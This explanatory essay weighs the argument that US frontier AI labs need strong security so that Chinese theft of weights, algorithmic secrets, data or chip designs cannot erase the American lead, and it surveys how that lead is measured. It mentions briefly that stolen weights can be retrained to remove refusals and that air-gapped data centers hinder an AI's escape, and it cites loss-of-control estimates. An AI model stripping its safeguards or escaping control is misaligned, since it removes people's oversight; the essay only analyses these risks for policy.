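# Preserving the US lead over China as a reason to secure AI labs

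## What American AI labs hold that could be stolen, and what a national lead means

A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known in the field as frontier labs. Many US national-security writers want these companies to guard their work far more closely. They argue that if China can copy what American labs make, American spending and talent give the US no advantage. Helen Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the country "cannot lead if adversaries have easy access to our best technology". Toner is the interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research center, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case at length in his 2024 essay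 *Situational Awareness*. This argument, that labs need strong security so that China cannot erase the American lead by theft, can be called the *lead-preservation rationale*.

This argument's keenest supporters are the "China hawks", who treat AI as a contest between states that the United States must win. They belong to both parties, and *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz, 2024) describes the Chinese threat as a rare point of agreement between Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Some hawks run technology companies. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full page of *The Washington Post* to tell President Trump that America must win "the AI War". The hawks disagree about what winning means, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. For some it means reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as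 capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, before China does. For others, such as the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, it means that the world runs on American chips and software.

### The four kinds of asset

Toner divides what a thief might want into the model itself and the three ingredients that go into it: algorithms, data and hardware.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called *model weights*, that training adjusts until the model does well at its tasks. Toner says the file for today's leading models is several terabytes, so getting it out of a company's network is hard but possible. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 online in July 2026 for anyone to download. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion numbers. At four bits each, these would fill 1.4 terabytes, and Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips,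 lists a file of about 1.56 terabytes.

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. With a few rounds of further training, the thief can also adapt the model to a new purpose or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

The thief still needs chips, and the number depends on the use. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommends eight top-end Nvidia or AMD processors for a single copy of Kimi K3. Lambda runs its copy on 16. A spy agency could use a few machines to run one copy that hunts for flaws in foreign software, but a company serving the same model to millions of customers would need data centers full of them.

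Running a stolen model costs even more if the model does its best work only when it computes for a long time on each question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a hypothetical in which labs stop increasing their spending on training and instead spend a hundred times more on running their models. A thief would then avoid the cost of training but still have to pay the cost of running the model, which would be much larger at the scale of today's popular models. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* draws a milder conclusion from the same possibility, which is that securing the weights becomes somewhat less valuable because computing power matters more relative to having the file.

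A stolen weights file also reveals little about how the lab trained the model, Banerjee points out in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, though it does show how the model is built. He adds that if the lab had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might get some of the company's research secrets by asking the model for them.

Those research secrets, or *algorithmic secrets*, are the second kind of asset. They are the unpublished know-how of designing and training models, including the architecture, the order of steps in a training run, practical tricks and untried ideas. Many are tiny. Toner says that a secret may take up only a sentence or a few in an internal document or chat message, and that secrets often travel between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and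 colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organization RAND, sorts them by the stage at which they help. Some improve the main training run. Others improve a model after it, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. The rest make the finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it.

Such secrets are worth stealing because a lab that has them needs fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which compounds to nearly a threefold saving each year. A rival lab without any of a year's improvements would therefore need almost three times as much computing to get the same result, and stealing them would remove that handicap.

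A stolen technique can also stay useful for longer than a single stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. A company that had stolen this idea before its publication could have used it in every language model it trained from then on. It would not have had a model to run immediately, and it would have needed chips, data and capable engineers to train one. A thief without these might still sell the secret to someone better equipped. Some secrets go stale within weeks, though, because another lab finds the same thing or something better.

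*Training data* comes third. A frontier lab holds trillions of words gathered from the internet and elsewhere, examples written by skilled people, large sets of human and machine ratings of answers, and text generated by AI models. A thief could train a model on this data without having to find, write or clean it, but would still need the chips, engineers and know-how to do the training.

A competitor can get some data of this kind without breaking into anything, through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its smaller, cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. A rival can open accounts with an American lab, put questions to its model in bulk and train on the answers, in breach of the lab's terms of service. This lets the rival speed up or skip some stages of development. Toner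 says the rival cannot copy a model wholesale this way, because it sees only the answers, not the weights.

The last asset is *chip designs*. The processors that train and run AI models are among the most complicated objects manufactured, and some labs help design them. Google, for example, develops its own, the TPU. A complete set of plans could save a rival chip designer years of work, but the thief would still need a leading-edge factory to make the chips. Toner notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC operates the overwhelming majority of those factories. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in which the lab argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, Chinese chipmakers have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, and cannot yet make fast memory at scale.

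Weights are a target for theft only where the developer keeps them private. Most leading American models are *closed-weight*, meaning that the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight* model, such as Kimi K3. *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025) on protecting data centers and models, sets open weights aside as a separate matter because there is no theft of weights to prevent. Keeping the weights private also lets a company watch for misuse, cut off a customer or fix a fault. Once it publishes them, it cannot call them back, and users can remove its safeguards. A company that publishes its weights need not publish its training data or methods, so it may still have secrets to protect.

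### What "the lead" can mean

Statements that America is ahead of China in AI refer to at least four different things, and theft bears on each of them differently.

The lead most often means the gap between the best publicly available American model and the best Chinese one, which analysts usually measure in months. A thief who copied the American model's weights would catch up the same day and could use the model without the lab's restrictions. The lab's next model would put the thief behind again, unless the thief could steal that one too or had taken enough know-how to build its equal.

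Labs also have models that the public cannot use, either because they are still being tested or because the lab reserves them for its own staff or chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. The lead in *internal models* is harder to measure than the lead in public ones, because outsiders seldom know what a lab has, but it may matter more. Toner told the senators that labs increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their own work. If AI systems come to do much of the work of AI researchers (*automated AI research*), each improved model speeds up the development of the next.

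Banerjee thinks the model most worth stealing is an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. He imagines OpenAI privately using a future system that makes its research five times as fast. A country that stole the system and had the chips to run it could speed up its own research by as much, and a country that was behind might move ahead. He sees less reason to steal an unreleased model that gives no such boost.

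A third meaning is *computing power*, or how many advanced chips a country's companies own or can rent. A shortage may not show in any one model, because a lab with few chips can still gather enough for one large training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this point about American export controls, which affect a single training run less easily than a whole industry. The shortage limits the other uses of chips, such as running experiments and serving customers. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which projects that all the AI chips the Chinese manufacturer Huawei makes in 2026 will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027.

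Breaking into an American AI lab can help China get more out of the chips it has, but it does not move any chips there. Algorithmic secrets reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and stolen weights free up the chips that would have been used to train a model of the same quality. Stolen chip designs would add to China's supply only once it had factories able to use them. Chinese companies do get restricted American chips by smuggling them in, or use them by renting time in data centers abroad, but better security at OpenAI or Google would not stop that.

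Finally, the lead can mean *use*: how widely a country's businesses, government and armed forces use AI, and how much of the rest of the world buys its systems. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the hawks' side, argues that leadership requires both invention and global adoption. China's government is promoting adoption at home through its "AI Plus" program, which, according to Brookings, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense. Anthropic ranks model quality as the most important part of the competition but accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

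Theft affects this lead only indirectly. A stolen model gives a ministry or an army a better tool, but the country that stole it must still reorganize its hospitals, train its officers and find foreign customers. Armed forces may be able to put a model to use quickly. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new ability, such as steering a swarm of drones, within weeks of having a model capable of it. A lack of computing power can still hold them back. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, expects many military applications to run in the commercial data centers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while some operational ones will need a separate supply of computing.

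### Two reasons to secure a lab

Two reasons to secure a lab are to keep a rival from catching up and to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Thiergart, who helps lead a task force on protecting labs from the most capable states, gives both. She says theft hands over very expensive intellectual property for free and, worse, lets the thief remove the safety training, after which the lab has no say in who uses the model or for what. In a 2024 report on model weights, RAND likewise warned of a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The two reasons can apply to different models. A system that halves the cost of designing an engine is worth keeping from a rival even if nobody could hurt anyone with it, and securing it for that reason is *value-based protection*. *Hazard-based protection* applies to a system that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, which needs guarding against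 a terrorist group as much as against Beijing, even if it has no commercial value. Often the same theft would do both kinds of damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a leaked research secret could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build, and that some secrets would also make dangerous abilities easier to acquire. The two reasons also overlap because, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, safety measures built around testing and restricting individual models largely depend on closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones, whose risks are harder to limit.

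## The argument that stolen AI erases the American lead

*Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, forecasts AI that can do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. It expects *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, by the end of the decade. Its chapter on security argues that American labs guard this work so poorly that they are in effect building it for China. Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but the argument needs six:

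1. The country with the most advanced AI will dominate economically and militarily.
2. The United States is ahead and will stay ahead if it keeps its secrets.
3. A rival can copy what puts it ahead.
4. China is able to take these things and will try harder as AI grows more valuable.
5. China could use what it took to draw level or pull ahead.
6. Labs left to themselves will protect their work too little, because each fears falling behind its competitors.

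He concludes that the labs must tighten their security immediately, and that only with the government's help could they withstand an all-out Chinese effort.

### What each premise needs

In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner defends the claim that AI will determine which countries hold power. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time and might even find ways to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could fire them.

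*Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term *decisive strategic advantage* to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". For AI to give a country that advantage, it would have to speed up research enormously, and the country's military would have to turn the results into working weapons before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner accepts that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and compensate in other areas. If AI turns out to be like those technologies, losing the lead would be damaging but survivable, and preventing that loss would justify less drastic security.

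His claim about the American lead was partly a forecast. In 2024 he rated Chinese models level with those of second-tier American labs at best, and he expected the gap to widen. Labs had stopped publishing their methods a couple of years earlier. They were also running out of text to train on, a problem he calls the data wall in his opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, while a large public copy of the web held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Further progress would require new methods, such as having models practice on problems and learn from their failures. He expected a few American labs to find these methods and the rest of the world to be stuck without them. That forecast depends on the methods being hard to rediscover, because secrecy does little to protect the lead if Chinese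 researchers can find them independently within months.

The easiest premise to grant is that China could copy the AI, since weights are a file and many secrets are short enough to explain in a conversation. It is less clear that China could use what it copied. Some people argue that training a large model takes *tacit knowledge*, skill that engineers learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese engineers already have this skill because they have trained large models. He argues that they would lack only the recipe, such as the model's architecture, which someone could explain in an hour-long call.

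He also expected China to have the computing hardware. It could make chips that were less efficient but usable, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity generating capacity as the United States has in total. Theft would therefore bring China level with the United States, and faster construction could put it ahead. China is still short of chips. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone.

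China can spy on technology companies, but it may not want to steal the best AI. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership did not yet believe in AGI. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Toner's center, warned a congressional commission against assuming that China shares the American fixation on having the best model. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) describes American companies as racing for capability regardless of cost, while China tries to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. China blocks American AI services, and when Lohn testified, it had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy.

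Lohn nevertheless thinks China's motive to steal American AI is growing, for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. The best models have begun to help hackers. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. The companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which a spy agency could use immediately.

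The last premise explains why a company would fail to protect something so valuable. Security slows research, and a lab that accepts the delay alone may lose to its competitors, while much of the harm from a Chinese theft falls on the rest of the country. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons and thinks the country would gain if every lab accepted some delay. He cites Google DeepMind as evidence of neglect. He thought it was perhaps the best protected lab, yet it rated itself 0 on a scale where 4 means some chance of resisting the most capable states.

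But competition also gives labs a reason to keep secrets, at least from one another. Aschenbrenner notes that trading firms such as Jane Street protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour. Rivalry alone therefore cannot explain weak security. The premise holds only if the nation loses more to a spy than the company does. That difference is greatest when the thief is a foreign army or intelligence service, which will never compete with the lab for customers.

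### Secrets measured in chips

Aschenbrenner compares secrets with chips by converting both into computing power, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, which is close to RAND's figure. His best evidence comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, a field in which researchers published most of their methods.

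The estimate leaves out improvements that labs make after the main training run, such as getting a model to work through a problem in steps. He cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI that found these techniques typically improve performance on many tests by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more computing power.

If a lab kept two years of the basic savings in computing to itself, a rival would need ten times as much computing to match it, and after four years a hundred times as much. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be "years ahead" by default, so he estimated that their secrets were worth 10 to 100 times more computing. He thought American export controls on chips made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs. On these figures, a leak of one year's methods, worth about three times as much computing, would cancel the effect of the controls.

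How much a theft would help depends heavily on how far behind the rival's own research is. Chinese labs find better methods too, so they gain only the ones they lack. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. If Chinese methods were also half a year behind, stealing the missing ones would be worth a factor of about 1.8 at Aschenbrenner's rate, far below 10. To reach the higher figures, American labs would have to keep their ideas secret for years or make one discovery worth far more than an average year's progress, and Aschenbrenner expected both.

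### Why GPT-4's weights hardly mattered

Aschenbrenner thought it would do little harm if China stole the models of the day, although readers often take his *Situational Awareness* as a warning that such a theft was imminent. Having the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, without the recipe "doesn't do that much for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), he wrote. He urged immediate action for two other reasons.

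In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the labs were already inventing the methods he expected to go into AGI. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, but a way past the data wall, the shortage of new training data, would still be useful in 2027. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some talked about them at parties in San Francisco. He concluded that these secrets needed the strongest protection years before model weights did.

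The other reason was that securing weights takes time. Keeping out China's best spies would require new hardware and redesigned data centers, which engineers would have to build, test and improve over several rounds. If AGI was three or four years away, the work had to start immediately. A lab that started late would reach the brink of superintelligence and have to choose between going ahead, which would give the result to China, and waiting for the security work while its lead shrank.

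The reason for protecting weights depends on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects it in 2040 could accept all six premises and still put off the special data centers for a decade. The reason for protecting secrets depends on how long an idea stays both useful and unknown to the rival, which RAND's report on algorithmic insights found can be weeks for some ideas and years for others.

His view that stealing GPT-4 would be of little use also does not apply to the models of 2026, because a spy agency could use a model like Mythos on the day of the theft, even without the recipe.

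### A stolen AI researcher, and time for safety

Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. He expected such a model to set off an *intelligence explosion*, a run of self-improvement that would take AI far beyond human ability within perhaps a year. A country that stole the model just before this began could start its own explosion without understanding how the lab had made the model. Even if that country had been far behind, "any lead the US had would vanish".

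The thief would still need chips, but the theft itself might be easier than it sounds. Aschenbrenner points out that labs would want to run their automated researchers in the large data centers that normally serve customers, and he worries that these will be less well guarded than the ones used for training. Automated AI research was a distant prospect in 2024 but has since become a standard part of the argument. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, warned in June against letting American progress strengthen China's security services just as AI systems "begin to accelerate their own development".

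Aschenbrenner's second fear was that this theft would leave too little time to make superintelligence safe. He thought a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin. The leading country could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems did as people intended, or use them to develop defenses against new weapons. With a lead of one or two months, any pause would let the rival overtake it, so each side would rush ahead for fear of the other. He expected the Chinese government to skip precautions altogether. *The Free World Must Prevail* describes a pause as a way to "cash in" part of the lead. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

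This claim brings together the two reasons for securing a lab. People who fear that humans will lose control of superintelligence would have reason to keep Chinese spies out even if they do not care which country is ahead, and so would hawks who think that fear is nonsense. Strong security might also reduce the risk of losing control, since it is harder for an AI to escape from a data center cut off from the internet.

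The lead can improve safety only if it is long enough and the government or company that has it is willing to give up some of it. A six-month pause would use up all of a six-month lead, even if nobody had stolen anything.

### Later versions of the argument

Later writers have mostly kept the claims that the labs are easy to steal from and that China would gain from the theft. They disagree about why the lead matters, and in one version of the argument, the US has no lead.

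In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) agree that superintelligence would be decisive, but say that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces soldiers and intelligence officers. They advise assuming that China knows all the American labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them on to its own leading companies. Researchers told them that a single insight that takes ten minutes to explain can make training ten times as efficient. They illustrate this with a hypothetical model that costs $10 billion to build with public methods and $1 billion with stolen ones.

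Proponents of this argument think that a theft of weights would erase an American lead in basic training or even put the United States behind, because the thief would have its own discoveries as well as the stolen ones, plus the money it saved on training. They concede that the United States could stay ahead with the same model by running it on more chips.

The brothers add two dangers, sabotage and loss of control. They describe a scenario in which China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly damages the lab's further work and has Chinese companies finish developing the superintelligence. They give typical estimates of 10% to 80% for the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, based on conversations with 12 current or former lab researchers.

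Their advice to assume that China has everything is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case. If Chinese companies had all the secrets in April 2025, then something else, such as chips or engineers, kept American models ahead, and guarding new secrets would preserve less of the lead than the brothers suppose. If the secrets did keep American models ahead, China cannot have had them all. The brothers could reply that stolen ideas take many months to put to use, but that would weaken their claim that there is no lead to lose. OpenAI also disputed part of their evidence. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article for *TIME*, a spokesperson said that a former researcher's claims about unfixed security holes "appear outdated".

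The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold also fears a Chinese monopoly on AGI but proposes a different remedy. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) compares the labs to private nuclear facilities. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and reserve classified methods, vetted staff and government-audited data centers for the most dangerous. His criteria for risk include how well a model plans and acts on its own and whether it has military uses. Arnold stresses that no company can hold off a state by itself, while Aschenbrenner stresses that labs are unwilling to pay for security. Arnold also says that China might reach AGI first more or less on its own, in which case no amount of security at American labs would preserve the lead.

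Other versions of the argument don't depend on superintelligence. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from the first half of 2025, starts from an American lead of 7 to 10 months and treats unreleased models as the most valuable target. It argues that China could use a stolen model for hacking and military work, and to speed up its own AI research. China could also get around its shortage of chips by distilling the large stolen model into small ones that are cheap to run, which would let Chinese companies undercut American ones on price. The piece also warns that Chinese hackers might come to know more about the labs' best models than American officials do. It treats the theft of a model that can do AI research as one harm among several, and mainly recommends shared intelligence and voluntary guidelines.

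*America's Endangered AI* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Heiding and Inglis, treats AI as the latest industry in a long history of Chinese theft and makes no forecast of AGI. Heiding and Inglis want Congress to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with binding minimum controls on how labs store weights and who can access them. Their argument holds even if superintelligence never arrives, and it applies to models that are merely valuable. It offers less support for the most expensive precautions, because the loss of a profitable product seldom justifies moving a company's staff into a bunker. They rely on a catalog of more than 300 serious incidents since 1995, but the defenders failed in every one, so the catalog cannot show how often defenses work.

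Mahmood, writing in April 2026, keeps most of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that companies underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm a theft does to the country. He also raises the risk of sabotage and the possibility that China will nationalize its AI industry, which would pool its scattered chips and make stolen technology easier to use. He calls the American lead slight and argues that it might be far larger than seven months if Chinese companies did not distill American models. His evidence is that the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the American ones by a few months, as they would if each release began with copying. But the gap would also be steady if Chinese researchers had started later and worked at the same pace.

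Counting distillation as theft changes what security has to do, because securing a data center doesn't prevent distillation. The label also matters for sanctions. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft".

These versions of the argument rely partly on one another. Mahmood quotes Aschenbrenner on the lack of background checks and the Harris brothers on a joke among researchers that their company is "the leading Chinese AI lab". Arnold relies on the Harris report and repeats a comparison of the labs' security to Swiss cheese that the investor Marc Andreessen had made earlier, in a passage Aschenbrenner quotes. Andreessen described his belief that China had fully penetrated the labs as "my own assumption".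 Much of the public case thus comes from a few insiders and their acquaintances, who may well be right, but other writers repeating their claims does not add evidence.

### Objections to the national-security framing

Some critics worry more about what governments will do if they believe the premises than about the premises themselves. They draw on *securitization theory*, a theory of how an issue comes to be seen as a threat to survival. Someone with authority declares the issue a mortal danger to something people value, the audience agrees, and measures that were unthinkable become acceptable. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears examined ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that where states failed to deal with these dangers, they had put protecting the nation ahead of protecting humanity.

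Critics say that telling Washington it must beat China or perish helps create the race. Americans once feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The framing may also defeat Aschenbrenner's own plan, because a government that has learned to treat every month of its lead as vital is unlikely to give up six months for safety tests. And if superintelligence would make nuclear deterrents useless, a rival that expected this would have a reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially.

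He argues that the agreement with China some people prefer would not hold. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a side that cheated might gain a permanent advantage, and each side would expect the other to cheat.

A better reply is that a country can secure its labs without racing. A government that wanted to pause, alone or by treaty, would also need to stop others from copying its models and carrying on without it. Some critics of the framing accept better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights, as long as governments treat them as ordinary policy and not as an emergency. The objection is stronger against the claim that a longer lead makes AI safer, because that claim depends on a guess about how leaders will behave when they have the most to gain by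 pressing on.

In The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a related complaint. She argues that raising barriers to technology in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. Her argument applies more to export controls than to lab security, which keeps a company's unpublished work private but leaves others free to do their own.

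Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication *Lawfare*, called the forecast of AGI by 2027 a series of leaps of faith. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060. He warned that leaders who believe a contest for survival will end in three years "could potentially rationalize almost anything", such as nationalizing the labs or shutting out foreign researchers. With ten more years, he argued, scientists could make progress on safety and governments could build trust.

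His technical evidence was soon out of date. He pointed out that no model had scored above 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people average 84%. By the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 had scored 75%, according to The Cipher Brief. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that over six years the typical expert forecast for the arrival of AGI also moved, from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033.

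Kannegieter's point about proportion does not depend on those scores. The less certain the date of AGI, the weaker the case for measures that are worthwhile only if it arrives soon. Aschenbrenner can reply that anyone who waits for certainty will start too late, because the work takes years. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different measures. Checking employees' backgrounds is worth doing on almost any timeline, but the value of rebuilding data centers to resist attacks by the most capable states depends on when AGI arrives.

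### Whether the secrets leaked

Aschenbrenner forecast that the labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months, or between June 2025 and June 2026. To confirm this, someone would have to show that a Chinese lab had an important American secret and got it from a leak. The lab could instead have learned the same idea from a published paper or a public model's answers, or its own researchers could have thought of it.

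Reasoning models show how hard it is to tell stolen ideas from independently discovered ones. Labs train these models by trial and error to work through a problem before answering, which is close to what Aschenbrenner meant by the "next paradigm". OpenAI built the first, and Mahmood recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, before most American companies had publicly matched OpenAI's. He attributes much of DeepSeek's success to distilling OpenAI's models. But Harris and Harris credit DeepSeek with three simple new techniques, later published, that made training an earlier model, V3, more than ten times as efficient. They take this as proof that small ideas can be very valuable. It is also evidence that a Chinese lab can find such ideas without stealing them. To the extent that DeepSeek found the ideas behind R1 itself, both the forecast of a leak and the belief that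 American labs would have the key ideas to themselves look weaker.

The two-year scorecard, which its author drafted with help from Anthropic's model Claude, marks a related prediction as wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected open models to fall far behind while secret methods gave American labs a lasting advantage. In mid-2026 the best open models were Chinese and about three to six months behind. The author concludes that locking down the labs "buys time, not denial". One reader answered that the open models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends only on gaining time, but it requires a year or two, so a few months would not be enough.

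No public evidence shows that the predicted leak took place. The best-known criminal case, against a former Google engineer, concerns files he took in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast. In a discussion under *How did Leopold do* (2026), another review of the essay, one reader argued that China had not mounted a state cyberattack to steal weights or secrets. Another doubted that evidence of espionage would have surfaced yet. That doubt is reasonable because spies can go unnoticed for years, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence against the forecast. The Harris brothers' assumption that China already has everything does not confirm the forecast.

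Aschenbrenner also said that the damage would soon be irreversible, a claim that is easier to judge. The labs have kept developing new ideas since 2024, so a leak in 2025 would have given China the ideas they had by then but not the ones from 2026. Even the Harris brothers, who believe that the leak has already happened, think the later ideas are worth protecting.

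## How large the lead is and how much of it a theft would transfer

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models from a few weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ mainly because analysts chose different tests and measured the gap on different dates.

### The gap in months

Most analysts measure the lead by taking a Chinese model's test score and looking up when an American model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open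 model.

The count is therefore shortest on the day of a release and grows daily until the next one. It also depends on what counts as a release. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese opinion column, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 24. The company published the weights eleven days later. Counted from the launch, the gap was only 53 days.

R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. The gap seems to be narrowing, although Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open model from 2024, only 71 days behind. Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests, found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

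The longest estimate of the lead comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI used a method from exam statistics that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). The chance is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high.

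DeepSeek's own results put the same model only two months behind. Each estimate may be accurate for the tests it used. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but a test on which every strong model scores near 100% can't show how far apart they are. The gap was much larger on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is the more trustworthy of the two for unfamiliar work, because companies can't train their models on private questions, even by accident, and because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance.

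Old tests cause a similar problem over longer periods. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, therefore compares models within separate eras, setting the best result in each era to 100. By its measure, DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. Such a near tie means the follower has mastered the old tasks, but the leader may already have moved on to harder ones.

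### Why hacking tests give a different picture

Estimates of the lead in hacking matter most for theft, because a spy agency could use a stolen model's hacking ability immediately. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it six to seven months behind. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

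Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter gap earlier in the year. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability, but one from February 2026 in hacking. Chinese models are therefore not always further behind in hacking than in other work.

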